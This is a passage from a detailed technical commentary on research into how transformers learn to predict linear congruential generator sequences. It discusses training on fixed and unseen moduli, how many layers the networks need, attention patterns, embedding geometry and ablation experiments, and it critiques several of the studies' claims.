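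Holding out 2048 prevents the network from learning a separate solution for that modulus. The network can still become familiar with binary digits, because moduli such as 512, 1024 and 1536 remain available for training, and the lowest ten bits of a sequence with modulus 2048 follow an LCG with modulus 1024. The test moduli that Tao and colleagues name for this task have no prime factors other than 2, 3, 5 and 7, which divide many of the training moduli. Their results therefore show that a network can generalize to a new modulus made of familiar primes, but not whether it could do so for a modulus such as 1331 = 11³, whose only prime factor is much rarer in training.

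### Why the number of moduli matters most

Tao and colleagues varied the numbers of training moduli, multipliers and increments, and found that accuracy on unseen moduli depended mainly on the number of moduli. The other two made only a marginal difference. This may be because a new modulus can change both which digits are useful and the distances at which they repeat, while a new multiplier at the same modulus doesn't change the lengths of the full-period digit cycles.

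In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a similar effect with simpler sequences. They trained two-layer transformers on a limited number of ten-state Markov chains, which are rules that give the probability of each next state from the current one. With few chains, the network memorized them and used the context only to identify which one had produced the sequence. Above a threshold number of chains, it abruptly learned to estimate the probabilities from the context, which also worked for new chains.

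Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race during training between the parts of the network that memorize and those that generalize. They also found evidence of a second, higher threshold, which they link to the number of chains the network can store. Between the two thresholds, the network first generalized, then shifted to memorizing as training continued. If networks trained on LCGs behave similarly, one trained on too few moduli could recognize those moduli but fail on new ones. Tao and colleagues report results consistent with this, but they do not trace such a race in their own networks.

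The one-quarter rule is a rough guide. Tao and colleagues state it without showing the measurements behind it, and they did not follow it for the network whose internals they later examined to study new moduli. They trained that network on only 128 moduli, with 128 multipliers and 128 increments for each, and tested it on moduli 1800, 2048 and 2352. The roughly 2.1 million training sequences, five times the usual number, may have compensated for the smaller variety of moduli.

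| Experiment | Training moduli | Multipliers × increments per modulus | Training sequences | Periods in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed modulus, standard | 1 | not stated | 100,000 | mixed |
| Unseen modulus, standard, test at 2048 | 512 | 28 × 28 | about 400,000 | mixed |
| Unseen modulus, network opened for study | 128 | 128 × 128 | 2,097,152 | mixed |
| Fixed modulus, 2^16 to 2^32 | 1 | 1024 × 1024 | 1,048,576 | full only |
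| Unseen modulus, test up to 2^16 | 32,768 | 128 × 1 | 4,194,304 | full-period multipliers where enough exist |

The last row prioritizes moduli as far as possible, with only one increment for each modulus. When the modulus is fixed, only a and c can vary. Tao and Barkeshli examined this case for LCGs with scrambled output at m = 2^16. They found that 1024 multipliers and 1024 increments, a small fraction of the valid values, were enough, and that adding more of one helped no more than adding more of the other. As the training set grew, accuracy at the 64th number of training sequences fell, while accuracy at the 128th number of test sequences rose. They interpret this as a shift from memorizing towards methods that generalize.

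### Counting the test multipliers

The description of the test set in that last network test calls for 64 different full-period multipliers at each modulus, but two of the three moduli have fewer than 64. At m = 2048, a full period requires a − 1 to be a multiple of 4, which allows 512 multipliers. At m = 1800, a − 1 must be a multiple of 60, which allows only 30 (1, 61, 121 and so on up to 1741). At m = 2352, a − 1 must be a multiple of 84, which allows only 28.

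There are enough valid increments, with 480 for modulus 1800 and 672 for modulus 2352. But there are only 30 valid multipliers for 1800 and 28 for 2352, so the test can include at most 30·64 = 1920 and 28·64 = 1792 different generators, instead of 4096.

Tao and colleagues do not say how they handled the shortage. They may have used every valid multiplier, or drawn 64 times with repetition, which would include about 27 of the 30 and 25 of the 28 on average. Either way, the test covers nearly all the valid multipliers, so the average accuracy isn't necessarily biased, but the number 64 overstates how many different multipliers were tested. Unusual multipliers also have more weight in a short list. For example, a = 1, which makes the generator add c at every step, is one of only 30 valid multipliers at m = 1800 but one of 512 at m = 2048.

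For the largest unseen-modulus experiment, Tao and colleagues describe a test set of 512 unseen multipliers and 64 unseen increments for each test modulus. One of those moduli, 2048, has only 512 full-period multipliers, so its test set would have to include all of them.

### How large the network has to be

Tao and colleagues found that one layer with one attention head is enough for the fixed-modulus task, for both m = 2048 and m = 7776. At m = 2048, each embedding has 768 entries, so even this shallow network has about 1.6 million adjustable numbers in its embedding table alone.

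The unseen-modulus task needs at least three layers; with fewer, accuracy on the last number in the context drops sharply. In one set of runs, Tao and colleagues compared networks with 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 layers at four embedding sizes between 512 and 1280. The same threshold appeared for test moduli of 1024, 4096 and 16,384, and the embedding size made little difference. They call the requirement universal, although all three moduli are powers of two.

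More attention heads also helped, and the gain from one head to two was substantial. In the head comparison at 4096, the embedding grew by 128 entries with every head, so a better score could have come from the larger embedding. The runs at 2048 are better evidence that the heads themselves matter, because the embedding stayed at 768 entries whatever the number of heads.

### Whether two layers are too few

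A sharp threshold could arise because no setting of the weights in a two-layer network solves the task, or because such a setting exists but training doesn't find it. Tao and colleagues leave this open, noting that it is generally unclear whether sharp effects of depth come from what a network can express or from what it can be trained to do.

The structure of the task gives some reason to think that depth is necessary. In the first layer, the relative attention that a position gives to two earlier positions depends only on the numbers and positions involved. It can't depend on an estimate of the modulus from the rest of the sequence, because the network hasn't made one yet. To look back 32 steps for one modulus and 49 for another, the network must first gather information about the modulus, then use it to direct attention in a later layer. If working out the higher digits takes another layer,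 the network needs three in total.

This argument assumes that the network uses digit cycles with a distance chosen for each modulus, but other methods need no such choice. For the moduli 1800 and 2352, the third-difference rule uses the latest three numbers whatever the multiplier, and only the final remainder depends on m. A first layer could collect those three numbers and the largest number so far, and a wide enough MLP block might store the remainders for many moduli. It is unknown whether a two-layer network of ordinary width could do this well, and Tao and colleagues do not prove that it couldn't.

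For every depth and embedding size, Tao and colleagues tried all sixteen combinations of four learning rates and four weight decay strengths, so the two-layer networks did not fail because of one unlucky setting. But the researchers measured accuracy at only one position after a limited number of training steps, so a smaller network might need more context instead of failing outright. With scrambled LCGs, Tao and Barkeshli found that larger networks were as accurate after 128 numbers as smaller ones were after 256.

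Failure after a fixed amount of training can also be misleading. In another of Tao and Barkeshli's experiments, at m = 2^20, a network that started from random weights had reached only 4% accuracy at the 640th number after 75,000 steps. The same kind of network learned the task when it started from weights trained on a smaller modulus, so it could represent a solution that training from random weights had not reached. A comparable experiment with two layers, or a two-layer solution with weights set by hand, would help settle the question for unseen moduli.

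Gibson and colleagues' work shows what a fuller explanation might look like. They cut connections one at a time to trace how their networks memorized Markov chains, and found that the best memorizing method used the attention and MLP blocks of both layers. This explains why a network needs at least two layers to show all the behaviours they studied. There is no equivalent explanation for the three layers in the unseen-modulus task.

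### A transformer with the generator built in

One way to show what a network can represent is to choose its weights by hand. In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, Li and Zeng (2026) state a theorem of this kind: a transformer with one layer and one attention head can simulate an LCG and generate n numbers, with width proportional to n and weights no larger than some polynomial in n.

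This doesn't explain the one-layer result of Tao and colleagues, because the proof in the extended version of Li and Zeng shows that the two networks face different problems. In that proof, the input at each position consists of the current number, its position and a constant 1. The attention part multiplies the number by a and uses the constant to add c, where a and c are entries in a weight matrix. The MLP block then takes the remainder after division by m. Since the input doesn't contain m either, m also has to be in the weights.

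For example, with the generator from the previous section (m = 2048, a = 5, c = 31), the attention part takes 712 and computes 5·712 + 31 = 3591. The MLP block then counts the positive multiples of 2048 that are no greater than 3591. There is one, so it subtracts 2048 once and gets 1543, the correct next number. Two hidden units can detect each multiple by switching from 0 to 1 as the input passes it.

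With a modulus of 2048 and an arbitrary multiplier, the quotient can be as large as 2047, so the method may need 2047 such detectors and the width has to grow. Five detectors are enough when the multiplier is known to be 5.

The printed proof contains two mistakes. Its formula for the quotient counts the multiples of the modulus that are at least as large as the input instead of those that are no larger, so for input 1 and modulus 2 it gives 1 instead of 0. The weight matrix also multiplies each coordinate of the input separately. That works if a whole number occupies one coordinate, but the proof describes the input as a binary vector, and multiplying each bit separately doesn't carry digits from one place to the next. A matrix that first adds up the bits with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on would solve this. Neither mistake affects the basic idea that one layer can apply a known linear rule and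 take a remainder.

The theorem doesn't cover in-context prediction. Its network needs new weights for each multiplier and never uses earlier numbers to identify the generator, whereas Tao and colleagues' one-layer network keeps the same weights for every test multiplier and increment. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether two layers can handle a new modulus. Li and Zeng's training experiments don't answer that question either, because they use the Mersenne Twister, a different and much more complex generator.

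### Copying comes first

In their standard training setup, Tao and colleagues adjusted the weights at each step using 256 sequences. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose from zero over the first 2048 steps. In the depth experiments, they trained for 100,000 steps for test moduli of 1024 and 4096, so a training set of 400,000 sequences passed through the network about 64 times. They doubled the number of steps for a test modulus of 16,384.

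During training, the network learns the easy sequences first. Tao and colleagues divided the training sequences by whether their period was shorter or longer than the context. The network can complete a short-period sequence by copying the numbers from one cycle earlier, and it learned to do this early in training. Accuracy on long-period sequences stayed low for much longer and then rose abruptly. In the unseen-modulus task, accuracy on the test moduli rose at the same time.

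Overall training accuracy can therefore be fairly high even when the network has learned little of interest. For m = 2048 and randomly chosen constants and seeds, 21 out of 32 sequences have a period of at most 256, including all those with even multipliers and many with odd ones. A network that only copied whole cycles would get about two thirds of its final predictions right on such a training set, but none right on full-period test sequences. Reporting accuracy separately for long-period sequences avoids this problem.

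Tao and colleagues call the late jump *grokking*, a term for a sudden rise in accuracy on held-out data long after the network began to fit its training data. The term fits the fixed-modulus task well, because test accuracy there jumps only when training accuracy is close to 100%, and the training error is much smaller than the test error before the jump. In the unseen-modulus task, the network had fitted only the easy part of the training data before the jump, and its accuracy on long-period training sequences and on test sequences improved together. This looks more like solving a hard problem late than like spending a long time memorizing its answers first.

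To see how the two groups affect learning, Tao and colleagues trained networks on each group alone. They used six layers, four heads and a context of 512, with 128 training moduli and 128 values each of a and c. When the network trained only on short-period sequences, it failed to generalize to the test moduli. When it trained only on sequences with periods above 512, it did generalize, and the delay disappeared. (Their text gives the limit for the short-period group as 256, while the caption of the figure gives 512.)

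Training on sequences with short periods fails because the network can solve every one by copying a whole cycle, so training doesn't require a rule that works before the first cycle ends. Not every large collection of LCG sequences is therefore suitable for training.

The reason the delay disappeared in the other run is less clear. Taking out the short sequences removes the easy task, but it also makes the training data more like the test data. At m = 2048, for example, about one in eight random sequences has full period, compared with one in two among those with a period above 512. The network may have learned sooner because copying no longer dominated its early training, because it was trained on more full-period examples, or both. Adding or removing short sequences while keeping the number of full-period ones constant could separate these effects.

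In practice, long-period training data works in either case. For their larger fixed-modulus experiments, Tao and colleagues trained only on full-period sequences.

### How training goes wrong

Even with suitable data and enough layers, transformers are difficult to train on the unseen-modulus task. The learning rate and *weight decay* are especially important. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at each step, which discourages solutions that rely on large weights. Tao and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, combined with weight decay of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 3.

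For a six-layer network, the range of combinations of settings that gave reasonable accuracy narrowed as the test modulus increased from 1024 to 16,384. The best combination also depended on the network's depth and embedding size, and on small changes in the training data, such as the number of moduli or sequences. Settings that work for one modulus may therefore fail for another, and changing the dataset requires a new search.

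Tao and colleagues describe this narrowing as surprising and don't give a cause. Under their standard recipe, a larger modulus changes several things at once. The list of tokens grows from 1228 to 19,660, because it has to cover moduli up to 1.2 times the test modulus. If the total remains at 400,000 sequences, the number of multipliers and increments for each training modulus falls from about 40 to about 10, so the network sees fewer examples of each modulus. Changing either the number of tokens or the number of examples per modulus while keeping the other fixed would show how much of the narrowing comes from the arithmetic itself.

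The narrow range also makes failures hard to interpret. Neighbouring learning rates in the search differ by a factor of about three, and most neighbouring values of weight decay by a factor of ten. If the workable region is smaller than these gaps, a search can miss it. The search could have missed workable settings for the two-layer networks too. Their consistent failure at several moduli and embedding sizes makes this less likely, but a finer search near the best three-layer settings would be a stronger test.

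## What the network computes when the modulus is fixed

Training is far less delicate when the modulus is fixed, and the network can be tiny. Tao and colleagues trained a network with one layer and one attention head on m = 2048, then examined each part. Its computation can happen only in the embedding table, the attention head and the MLP block. At the end, the network compares the resulting vector with the embedding of every number from 0 to 2047 and gives the best match the highest probability. (It uses the same table for input and output, which is called *weight tying*.) A *skip connection* carries the latest number's vector around the head and the MLP block, so that number stays available whichever numbers the head attends to.

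Tao and colleagues propose that the network works in three steps:

1. It represents each number by its digits in the prime bases that divide m, which for 2048 means its bits.
2. It looks back 2^k places and copies the lowest k bits.
3. It uses these jumps to predict the higher bits.

The evidence for copying includes a direct intervention on the network. The last step is described only by its result, and the arithmetic behind it is still unknown.

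### Accuracy by position and by bit

Accuracy on the test sequences rises in steps as the context grows, with each step exactly at a power of two. When Tao and colleagues plotted several multipliers and increments separately, the curves coincided. They also wrote each prediction and correct answer in binary and scored the eleven bits separately. The model predicts more bits correctly with longer contexts, again with sharp changes at powers of two. This timing fits the bits' periods, since the lowest k bits have completed a cycle by position 2^k.

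The product of the eleven per-bit accuracies matches the overall accuracy, both for this network and for one with four heads, as it would if errors in different bits were independent. For example, a predictor that gets seven bits right and guesses the other four at random gets the whole number right 1 time in 16, which is also the product of its per-bit accuracies. A predictor that recovered a and c exactly for half of the sequences and guessed on the rest would get each bit right about three quarters of the time, so the product would be about 4%, but it would get the whole number right about half the time. The match therefore makes it unlikely that, at a given position, the network solves some sequences completely and fails on others. When only one bit is uncertain, the product always equals the overall accuracy, so the comparison is uninformative.

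The per-bit curves are computed from the network's outputs, so Tao and colleagues overstate the case when they call them direct evidence that the network develops and uses binary representations internally. Second differences would also produce such steps. Tao and Barkeshli later found steps at powers of two with scrambled LCGs too. They attribute those steps to bit-wise patterns that survive the scrambling, but did not study what the patterns are.

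### How the embeddings arrange the numbers

The tokens are only labels, so a binary representation would have to begin in the embedding table. Tao and colleagues examined the table with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction separates the 2048 embeddings into even and odd numbers, and the second and third together group them by remainder mod 4. They report that other directions group the numbers modulo further powers of two, and illustrate this with the first six principal components of the embeddings from a network trained on m = 512.

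Tao and colleagues also measured the *cosine similarity* of pairs of embeddings, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Numbers that lie 2^k apart have similar embeddings, and the similarity grows with k. The similarity therefore depends on how many of the lowest bits match, although Tao and colleagues summarize the result as numbers with more bits in common being more similar. For example, 5 shares ten of its eleven bits with both 4 and 1029. It differs from 4 in the lowest bit and from 1029 in the highest, so by their measurements its embedding is much closer to that of 1029.

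The network uses two directions for the second lowest bit, although one would be enough if the table stored each bit separately. Placing four groups at the corners of a square takes two directions, so the table looks more like a representation of remainders mod 4 than of separate bits. This would make addition easier, because adding 1 mod 4 is a quarter turn that moves each group to the next corner, whereas separate bits would need a carry.

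The embeddings start as random vectors, so training must have produced this arrangement, which also depends on what the network has to predict. When Tao and Barkeshli trained networks on a scrambled generator that rotates its output bits, the leading components grouped numbers by their runs of zeros instead of by their low bits. The network never receives m as an input and doesn't factor it in the usual sense, although Tao and colleagues describe it as learning the prime factorization of m. Its embeddings reflect the remainders that were useful in training.

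Principal components cannot show whether the rest of the network uses the information. The first few can also miss most of the variation in the embedding table. In the scrambled-generator network, the first four account for only about 15% of it. A direct test would be to remove the odd-even direction from the embeddings and check whether accuracy falls more on the lowest bit than on the others. For the fixed-modulus network, Tao and colleagues intervened on attention instead.

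### Which earlier numbers the head uses

To predict x(t), the head puts its largest weight on x(t−2^k), where 2^k is the largest power of two that does not exceed t, and its second largest on x(t−2^(k−1)). At position 100, these are x(36) and x(68), which are 64 and 32 places back. In a plot of the weights, these two distances appear as bright lines. Fainter lines appear at intermediate distances that are multiples of smaller powers of two.

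(The caption of that plot counts the distances from the position where the network makes its prediction, which holds x(t−1). Taken literally, this would put the largest weight on x(t−1−2^k), whose low bits match the latest number and not the next one. The main text counts from the number to be predicted, and only that version allows direct copying.)

The head has to locate x(t−2^k) by its position. It cannot use the term's low bits, because those depend on a and c, and a single layer has no estimate of either when it computes its attention weights. But the distance back to x(t−2^k) is the same for every sequence, so training can store it in the model's parameters. This would also explain why the accuracy curves for different multipliers and increments rise at the same places.

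The largest attention weight is on the number a copying method would need, since x(t) and x(t−2^k) have the same lowest k bits. But attention weights alone don't show what the network does with a number, because a heavily weighted vector has no effect on the prediction if later steps don't use it. For this reason, *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), which studies a different task, treats its attention maps as descriptive and gets its causal evidence by changing the input. For example, replacing one pair of inputs changed the corresponding prediction 62 to 74% of the time.

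### Masking the other numbers

In a similar test, Tao and colleagues masked the head's attention at every position, keeping only the earlier number with the largest weight. The network could still copy the lowest k bits, but it could no longer predict the higher ones. When they kept the two numbers with the largest weights, copying improved, but predictions of the higher bits remained poor.

These *ablations* give the strongest evidence for the copying step. They show that the number 2^k places back and the latest number, which still arrives through the skip connection, are together enough for the low bits. They don't show that the number 2^k places back is necessary. Hiding only that number would test this, and the effect should be mild, because the number half as far back has all but one of the same low bits.

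The failure on the higher bits is harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues conclude that the fainter lines carry information the network needs to predict those bits. This is plausible, but masking also changes the mixture that reaches the MLP block. Depending on how the mask is applied, the remaining number either receives all the weight or leaves the sum weaker than usual. The MLP block never received such inputs in training, so it could fail on them even if they contained enough information.

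The improvement from one number to two suggests that this distortion matters. The second number shares only k − 1 low bits with x(t), all of which the first already supplies, so any help it gives with copying probably comes from bringing the MLP block's input closer to its usual input. The distortion may also cause some of the damage to the higher bits. Copying works despite the distortion, which makes that result more convincing.

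A cleaner test would keep the attention weights and replace the numbers on the faint lines with numbers from another sequence. Tao and colleagues took a similar precaution in their later work on unseen moduli. When they disabled a whole head, they replaced its output with an average value instead of zero to preserve the scale of the signal.

### Neurons that respond periodically

The MLP block receives the mixture from the head and the latest number, and its output has to single out one number. To see how, Tao and colleagues ran one generator (a = 1589, c = 629) from all 2048 seeds. They recorded the hidden neurons at position 129, where the network has received x(129) and has to predict x(130). For each value of x(130), only a few neurons were active. Each neuron they plotted responded at regularly spaced values of x(130), and the spacing differed from neuron to neuron.

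This pattern alone doesn't show that the neurons compute the next number, x(130). With a and c fixed, x(129) determines x(130), and their remainders are related. For instance, the remainder of x(130) mod 8 determines that of x(129), though the two usually differ. A neuron that responded only to x(129) would therefore also appear periodic when plotted against x(130). Varying a and c while holding x(129) constant would distinguish between the two explanations.

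The neurons' contributions to the output are more informative. For a single input sequence, Tao and colleagues switched off all the hidden neurons except one and compared the MLP block's output with the embedding of every number. They left out the skip connection, which would have distorted the comparison because weight tying tends to make it favour the latest number and others with similar embeddings. The remaining neuron raised the scores of a regularly spaced set of candidates that included the correct number. As they switched more neurons back on, the patterns reinforced each other at the correct number, which stood out increasingly clearly.

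If the correct number is 1216, for example, a neuron whose pattern repeats every 64 numbers supports 1216 and 31 other candidates, which neurons with other patterns have to eliminate. If all the patterns repeated every 1024 numbers or a divisor of 1024, their sum would also repeat every 1024, and 192 would score as high as 1216. Some neurons must therefore distinguish numbers that differ only in the highest bit. Silencing neurons in groups, sorted by how often their patterns repeat, and measuring the accuracy of each bit would identify them. Tao and colleagues show how the patterns add up, but they do not trace how attention to particular earlier numbers produces them.

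### A modulus with two prime factors

To check whether these results were specific to binary numbers, Tao and colleagues trained one-layer networks, with one head and with four, on m = 7776 = 2^5·3^5. The training curves looked much the same as for 2048. They then wrote the predictions in the RNS representation, as five binary and five base-3 digits, and scored each digit separately. The product of the ten accuracies again matched the overall accuracy.

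If the network mishandled the base-3 part, the errors should show up here, since binary digits describe these sequences badly. The match also suggests that mistakes in the remainder mod 32 are largely independent of mistakes in the remainder mod 243, as they would be if the network handled the two separately. The pattern in the outputs therefore seems to follow the factors of the modulus. The evidence would be stronger if the match broke down when the same predictions were scored in an unsuitable base.

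The results for 7776 include only training and accuracy curves, with no embedding or attention plots, so they don't show how one head handles both binary and base-3 digits. It could attend to the number 32 places back, which has the same five binary digits as the next number, and the number 243 places back, which has the same five base-3 digits. Or it could attend to a single number 216 = 6^3 places back, which has the same lowest three digits in each base.

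The modulus 7776 is also an easier test of the last step in the proposed algorithm. Copying alone gives perfect predictions for this modulus from position 243 onward, so high accuracy late in the context is evidence of some further computation for 2048 but not for 7776.

### What could produce the high bits

Tao and colleagues say the detailed mechanism for the higher digits "remains unclear" for unseen moduli, though they expect it to resemble the one for a fixed modulus. Their conclusion nevertheless states that they have uncovered the algorithm for both tasks. For a fixed modulus, they explain the high bits by the r-step iteration. For instance, when m = 2048, taking only every 32nd number shortens the highest bit's period from 2048 steps to 64, which should make it easier to predict.

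Taking only every 32nd number simplifies the rule that connects the numbers. Each 32-step jump adds the same amount, which is why the second-difference rule works at that spacing. Shorter periods cannot be the whole explanation, because skipping numbers also leaves fewer of them to learn from. A context of 256 numbers contains only eight that are 32 places apart. Eight steps out of 64 is one eighth of a cycle, the same fraction as 256 out of 2048.

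From position 64 to 127, the head puts its two largest weights on exactly the numbers that this rule uses:

x(t) = 2·x(t−32) − x(t−64), reduced mod 2048.

With a = 1589, c = 629 and seed 0, the sequence has x(0) = 0, x(32) = 1632 and x(64) = 1216. Copying the lowest six bits of x(0) narrows x(64) to the 32 multiples of 64. The difference rule gives 2·1632 − 0 = 3264, which is 1216 modulo 2048, the correct value. The table shows how much of the next number could be determined from the two favoured numbers at other positions, for any full-period multiplier.

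| Position | Largest weight | Second largest | Bits from copying | Bits from the second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–31 | 16 back | 8 back | 4 | at least 8 |
| 32–63 | 32 back | 16 back | 5 | at least 10 |
| 64–127 | 64 back | 32 back | 6 | all 11 |
| 128–255 | 128 back | 64 back | 7 | all 11 |

If the network relied on this rule alone, keeping the top two numbers should have preserved its accuracy on every bit from position 64 onwards. Accuracy on the higher bits remained poor, which counts against that explanation. The overlapping accuracy curves are weaker evidence against it. The rule's accuracy at position 16 depends on the multiplier, so the curves should separate if the comparison includes multipliers as different as 5 and 65. But half of the full-period multipliers, including 1589, behave like 5 in this respect, so a small selection might miss the difference.

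The masking result does not entirely exclude the rule, because the MLP block might apply it only when its input also contains the usual contributions from the faint lines. The relative attention weights neither support nor exclude the rule. The head gives more weight to the farther number, whereas the rule multiplies the nearer number by 2 and the farther one by −1. However, the attention weights need not match these coefficients, because the MLP block can transform the mixture before the network scores the candidates.

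A difference rule with more terms would give the faint lines a purpose. At position 32 in the same sequence, the two favoured numbers are x(0) = 0 and x(16) = 304. Their second difference predicts 2·304 − 0 = 608, but the correct number is 1632, exactly 1024 more. Ten bits are right and the highest is wrong. The numbers 8 and 24 places back, at distances where faint lines can fall, are x(24) = 840 and x(8) = 24. Using all four in a fourth-difference rule gives

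4·840 − 6·304 + 4·24 − 0 = 1632,

which is correct. A network that used such a rule would also lose high bits when an experimenter masked everything but the top two numbers. This makes the rule a candidate, but nobody has shown that the network computes it. It might instead combine several rough estimates, or use the extra numbers to work out something about a and c.

Transformers can learn rules of this general kind. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained networks on sequences in which each number is a fixed combination of the previous three, mod 127. If each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous number minus the one four places back. This shortcut uses two earlier numbers instead of three but needs one from further back. When such a shortcut became available only a few positions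 after the original rule, the networks learned it readily and struggled to learn the original. The difference rules at m = 2048 offer a similar advantage, since their coefficients are the same for every full-period a and c, so the network's weights could store them. However, each sequence in that experiment followed one known rule, whereas the LCG network has to handle many generators.

Changing one earlier number at a time would test the second-difference rule directly. If the network used this rule at position 100, raising the number 32 places back by 16 should raise the prediction by 32, and raising the number 64 places back by 16 should lower it by 16, both mod 2048. Under a fourth-difference rule, numbers at four distances would affect the prediction, and the shifts would be different. If the network only copied, changing the number 32 places back would not affect the high bits of the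 prediction. The altered sequences would no longer follow an LCG, so a result that matched none of these patterns would be hard to interpret, but consistent shifts of the expected size would be strong evidence for the corresponding rule.

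## What the network computes when the modulus is new

When the modulus is new, a network cannot rely on jump distances stored in its weights and must determine the useful ones from the context. To see how, Tao and colleagues examined a four-layer network they had trained on 128 moduli up to 2457, keeping 1800, 2048 and 2352 for testing.

They propose that the network works in three steps:

1. The embeddings and several first-layer heads encode each number's remainders modulo various small primes and their products.
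2. Another first-layer head estimates the modulus from the largest number in the context.
3. Later layers use both to find the digits that suit this modulus, then copy the low digits and compute the high ones much as in the fixed-modulus case.

The experiments by Tao and colleagues suggest that the network prepares several kinds of remainder for every sequence, and that later layers use those that fit. Their abstract shortens this to estimating the modulus and then using prime factorizations. That could be read as saying that the network factors its estimate, which would be a more complicated process than the one the experiments point to.

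### Why one set of digits is not enough

The token for 1000 has the same embedding in every sequence, but the most useful description of 1000 depends on the modulus. For m = 2048, it is the binary form 01111101000. For m = 1800 = 8·9·25, it is the remainders 0 mod 8, 1 mod 9 and 0 mod 25. For m = 2352 = 16·3·49, it is 8 mod 16, 1 mod 3 and 20 mod 49.

| Modulus | Digits in the RNS representation | Steps until they repeat |
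|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 3 binary, 2 base-3, 2 base-5 | 2, 4, 8; 3, 9; 5, 25 |
| 2048 | 11 binary | 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2048 |
| 2352 | 4 binary, 1 base-3, 2 base-7 | 2, 4, 8, 16; 3; 7, 49 |

A digit that repeats regularly for one modulus can be irregular for another. The fourth-lowest bit has a period of 16 when m = 2048 or 2352, but not when m = 1800. Taking the remainder mod 1800 means subtracting 1800 some number of times, and 1800 is 8 more than a multiple of 16, so each subtraction flips that bit. The number of subtractions depends on the full value of the number being reduced, so the lowest four bits of one term no longer determine the lowest four bits of the next.

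The representations for these three moduli overlap, although Tao and colleagues call the representations for different moduli incompatible. All three moduli are multiples of 8, so the lowest three bits follow the same pattern of periods in each. Remainders mod 3 are useful for both 1800 and 2352. A network can therefore reuse much of what it computes, as long as something in the context determines which other digits to add.

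### Size, parity and remainders mod 3 in the embeddings

In the fixed-modulus network, the leading directions of the embedding table separate numbers by their lowest bits. Tao and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the embeddings of the network for new moduli and found that they instead form an open arc, roughly a semicircle, along the first component. The second component separates even numbers from odd ones, and the second and third together group numbers by their remainders mod 2 and mod 3.

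Networks trained on arithmetic with one modulus often arrange their number embeddings in a closed circle, which suits modular arithmetic because m − 1 is followed by 0. Tao and colleagues suggest that the arc stays open here because the numbers wrap around at a different place for each modulus, so no single number always comes just before 0.

That explanation is reasonable, but an arc is weak evidence for it, because ordered data often produce one without any modular arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) predicts that representations of historical years, which are ordered but don't wrap around, form an open loop, and reports that they do. *Impact of Data Preprocessing on Integrative Matrix Factorization of Single Cell Data* describes the "arch" or "horseshoe" as a common distortion in principal component analysis of data that contain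 a gradient or a sequence. It is safer to conclude that the embeddings encode approximate size, which a later part of the network would also need to find the largest number in the context.

Tao and colleagues believe that remainders mod 2 and mod 3 are prominent because 2 and 3 are the most common prime factors in the training set. Among 128 randomly chosen moduli, about 64 would be multiples of 2, 43 of 3, 26 of 5, and 18 of 7.

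### Attention heads for different primes

Tao and colleagues examined each first-layer head separately by setting the outputs of the others to zero. They ran sequences starting from every possible number and applied principal component analysis to the remaining head's output at the starting position. The leading components grouped numbers by their remainder mod 14 for one head, mod 4 for another and mod 3 for a third. Two more heads dealt with remainders mod 5. The groups persisted when the researchers changed the modulus, the multiplier, the increment, the seed or the position.

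At the starting position, a head can attend to only one number, so its output consists of weighted sums of the entries in that number's (rescaled) embedding, plus a constant for the position. Such sums are unlikely to produce clean groups mod 7 unless the embeddings already contain some trace of them. The head is therefore probably extracting remainders mod 7 that are already in the embedding table, in directions with less variance than the first three components.

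To test whether later layers use these groups, Tao and colleagues disabled heads one at a time and measured the accuracy of each digit.

| Test modulus | Disabled head | Effect on the digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2352 | mod 14 | Both base-7 digits lost completely; binary and base-3 digits worse but above chance |
| 2352 | mod 3 | Clear losses, largest for the base-3 digit |
| 2352 | binary | Performance "obliterated" |
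| 2048 | mod 4 | All eleven bits lost |
| 2048 | mod 14 | Large losses, but some ability remains |
| 2048 | mod 3 | Slight gains for some bits at early positions; minimal losses elsewhere |
| 1800 | mod 3 | Base-3 digits drastically worse; binary and base-5 digits largely intact |

The results are more convincing together than any single row is. Disabling the mod-3 head mostly damaged the base-3 digits of the two moduli that have them. If it had simply disrupted the network, performance should also have suffered at 2048. The mod-14 head mattered at 2048 as well, which makes sense because a remainder mod 14 also gives the parity.

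The heads' roles are not fully separate, though. Tao and colleagues attribute the collapse at 2352 without the binary head to that modulus's many binary digits, but this accounts for only the four binary digits, not the other three. Some losses also include digits that the groups visible in the plots do not distinguish. Remainders mod 14 contain only the lowest base-7 digit, yet the network lost both base-7 digits without the head that showed this grouping. Remainders mod 4 contain only two bits, yet all eleven bits failed. The heads may carry more information than their leading components show, or the network may need the low digits to compute the higher ones.

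The slight improvement at 2048 is more unusual. Tao and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the network is uncertain which representation applies. On this view, remainders mod 3 interfere with binary digits in the later layers, so removing the remainders helps when the modulus is a power of two. The improvement occurs at early positions, where the context gives less information about the modulus, which fits this interpretation. However, the gain is marginal and comes from a single trained network, so it would need to be repeated in others before it could be strong evidence.

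If the researchers' formula is taken literally, replacing each disabled head's output with an average value may be close to setting it to zero. The formula averages over the components of the output as well as over the sequences and positions, so every component receives the same number. Positive and negative components would largely cancel in such an average. Standard GPT-style networks also subtract the mean of the components before the next layer, which would remove a shared constant entirely. Averaging each component separately would avoid this. The differences between heads remain informative because all of them received the same treatment.

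### Estimating the modulus from the largest number

One first-layer head shows no strong grouping by remainder. Tao and colleagues found that it attends only to the largest numbers so far in the sequence with m = 2048, a = 5, c = 31 and seed 1. These numbers appear as a few vertical lines in a plot of the attention weights because many later positions attend to each one.

A single layer can do this without information about a, c or m. The attention weight on an earlier number depends on its embedding, and the embeddings encode size, so a head can give larger numbers higher scores.

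The researchers then compared the head's output with the embeddings of all numbers below 2048. It was consistently most similar to the largest numbers in the context, and the closest match was 2033. Computing the sequence shows that its running maximum reaches 2002 at x(23), 2030 at x(51) and 2033 at x(176), and that 2033 is the largest number in a 256-number context. The head's output therefore reflects the largest number seen, which is only a lower bound on the modulus.

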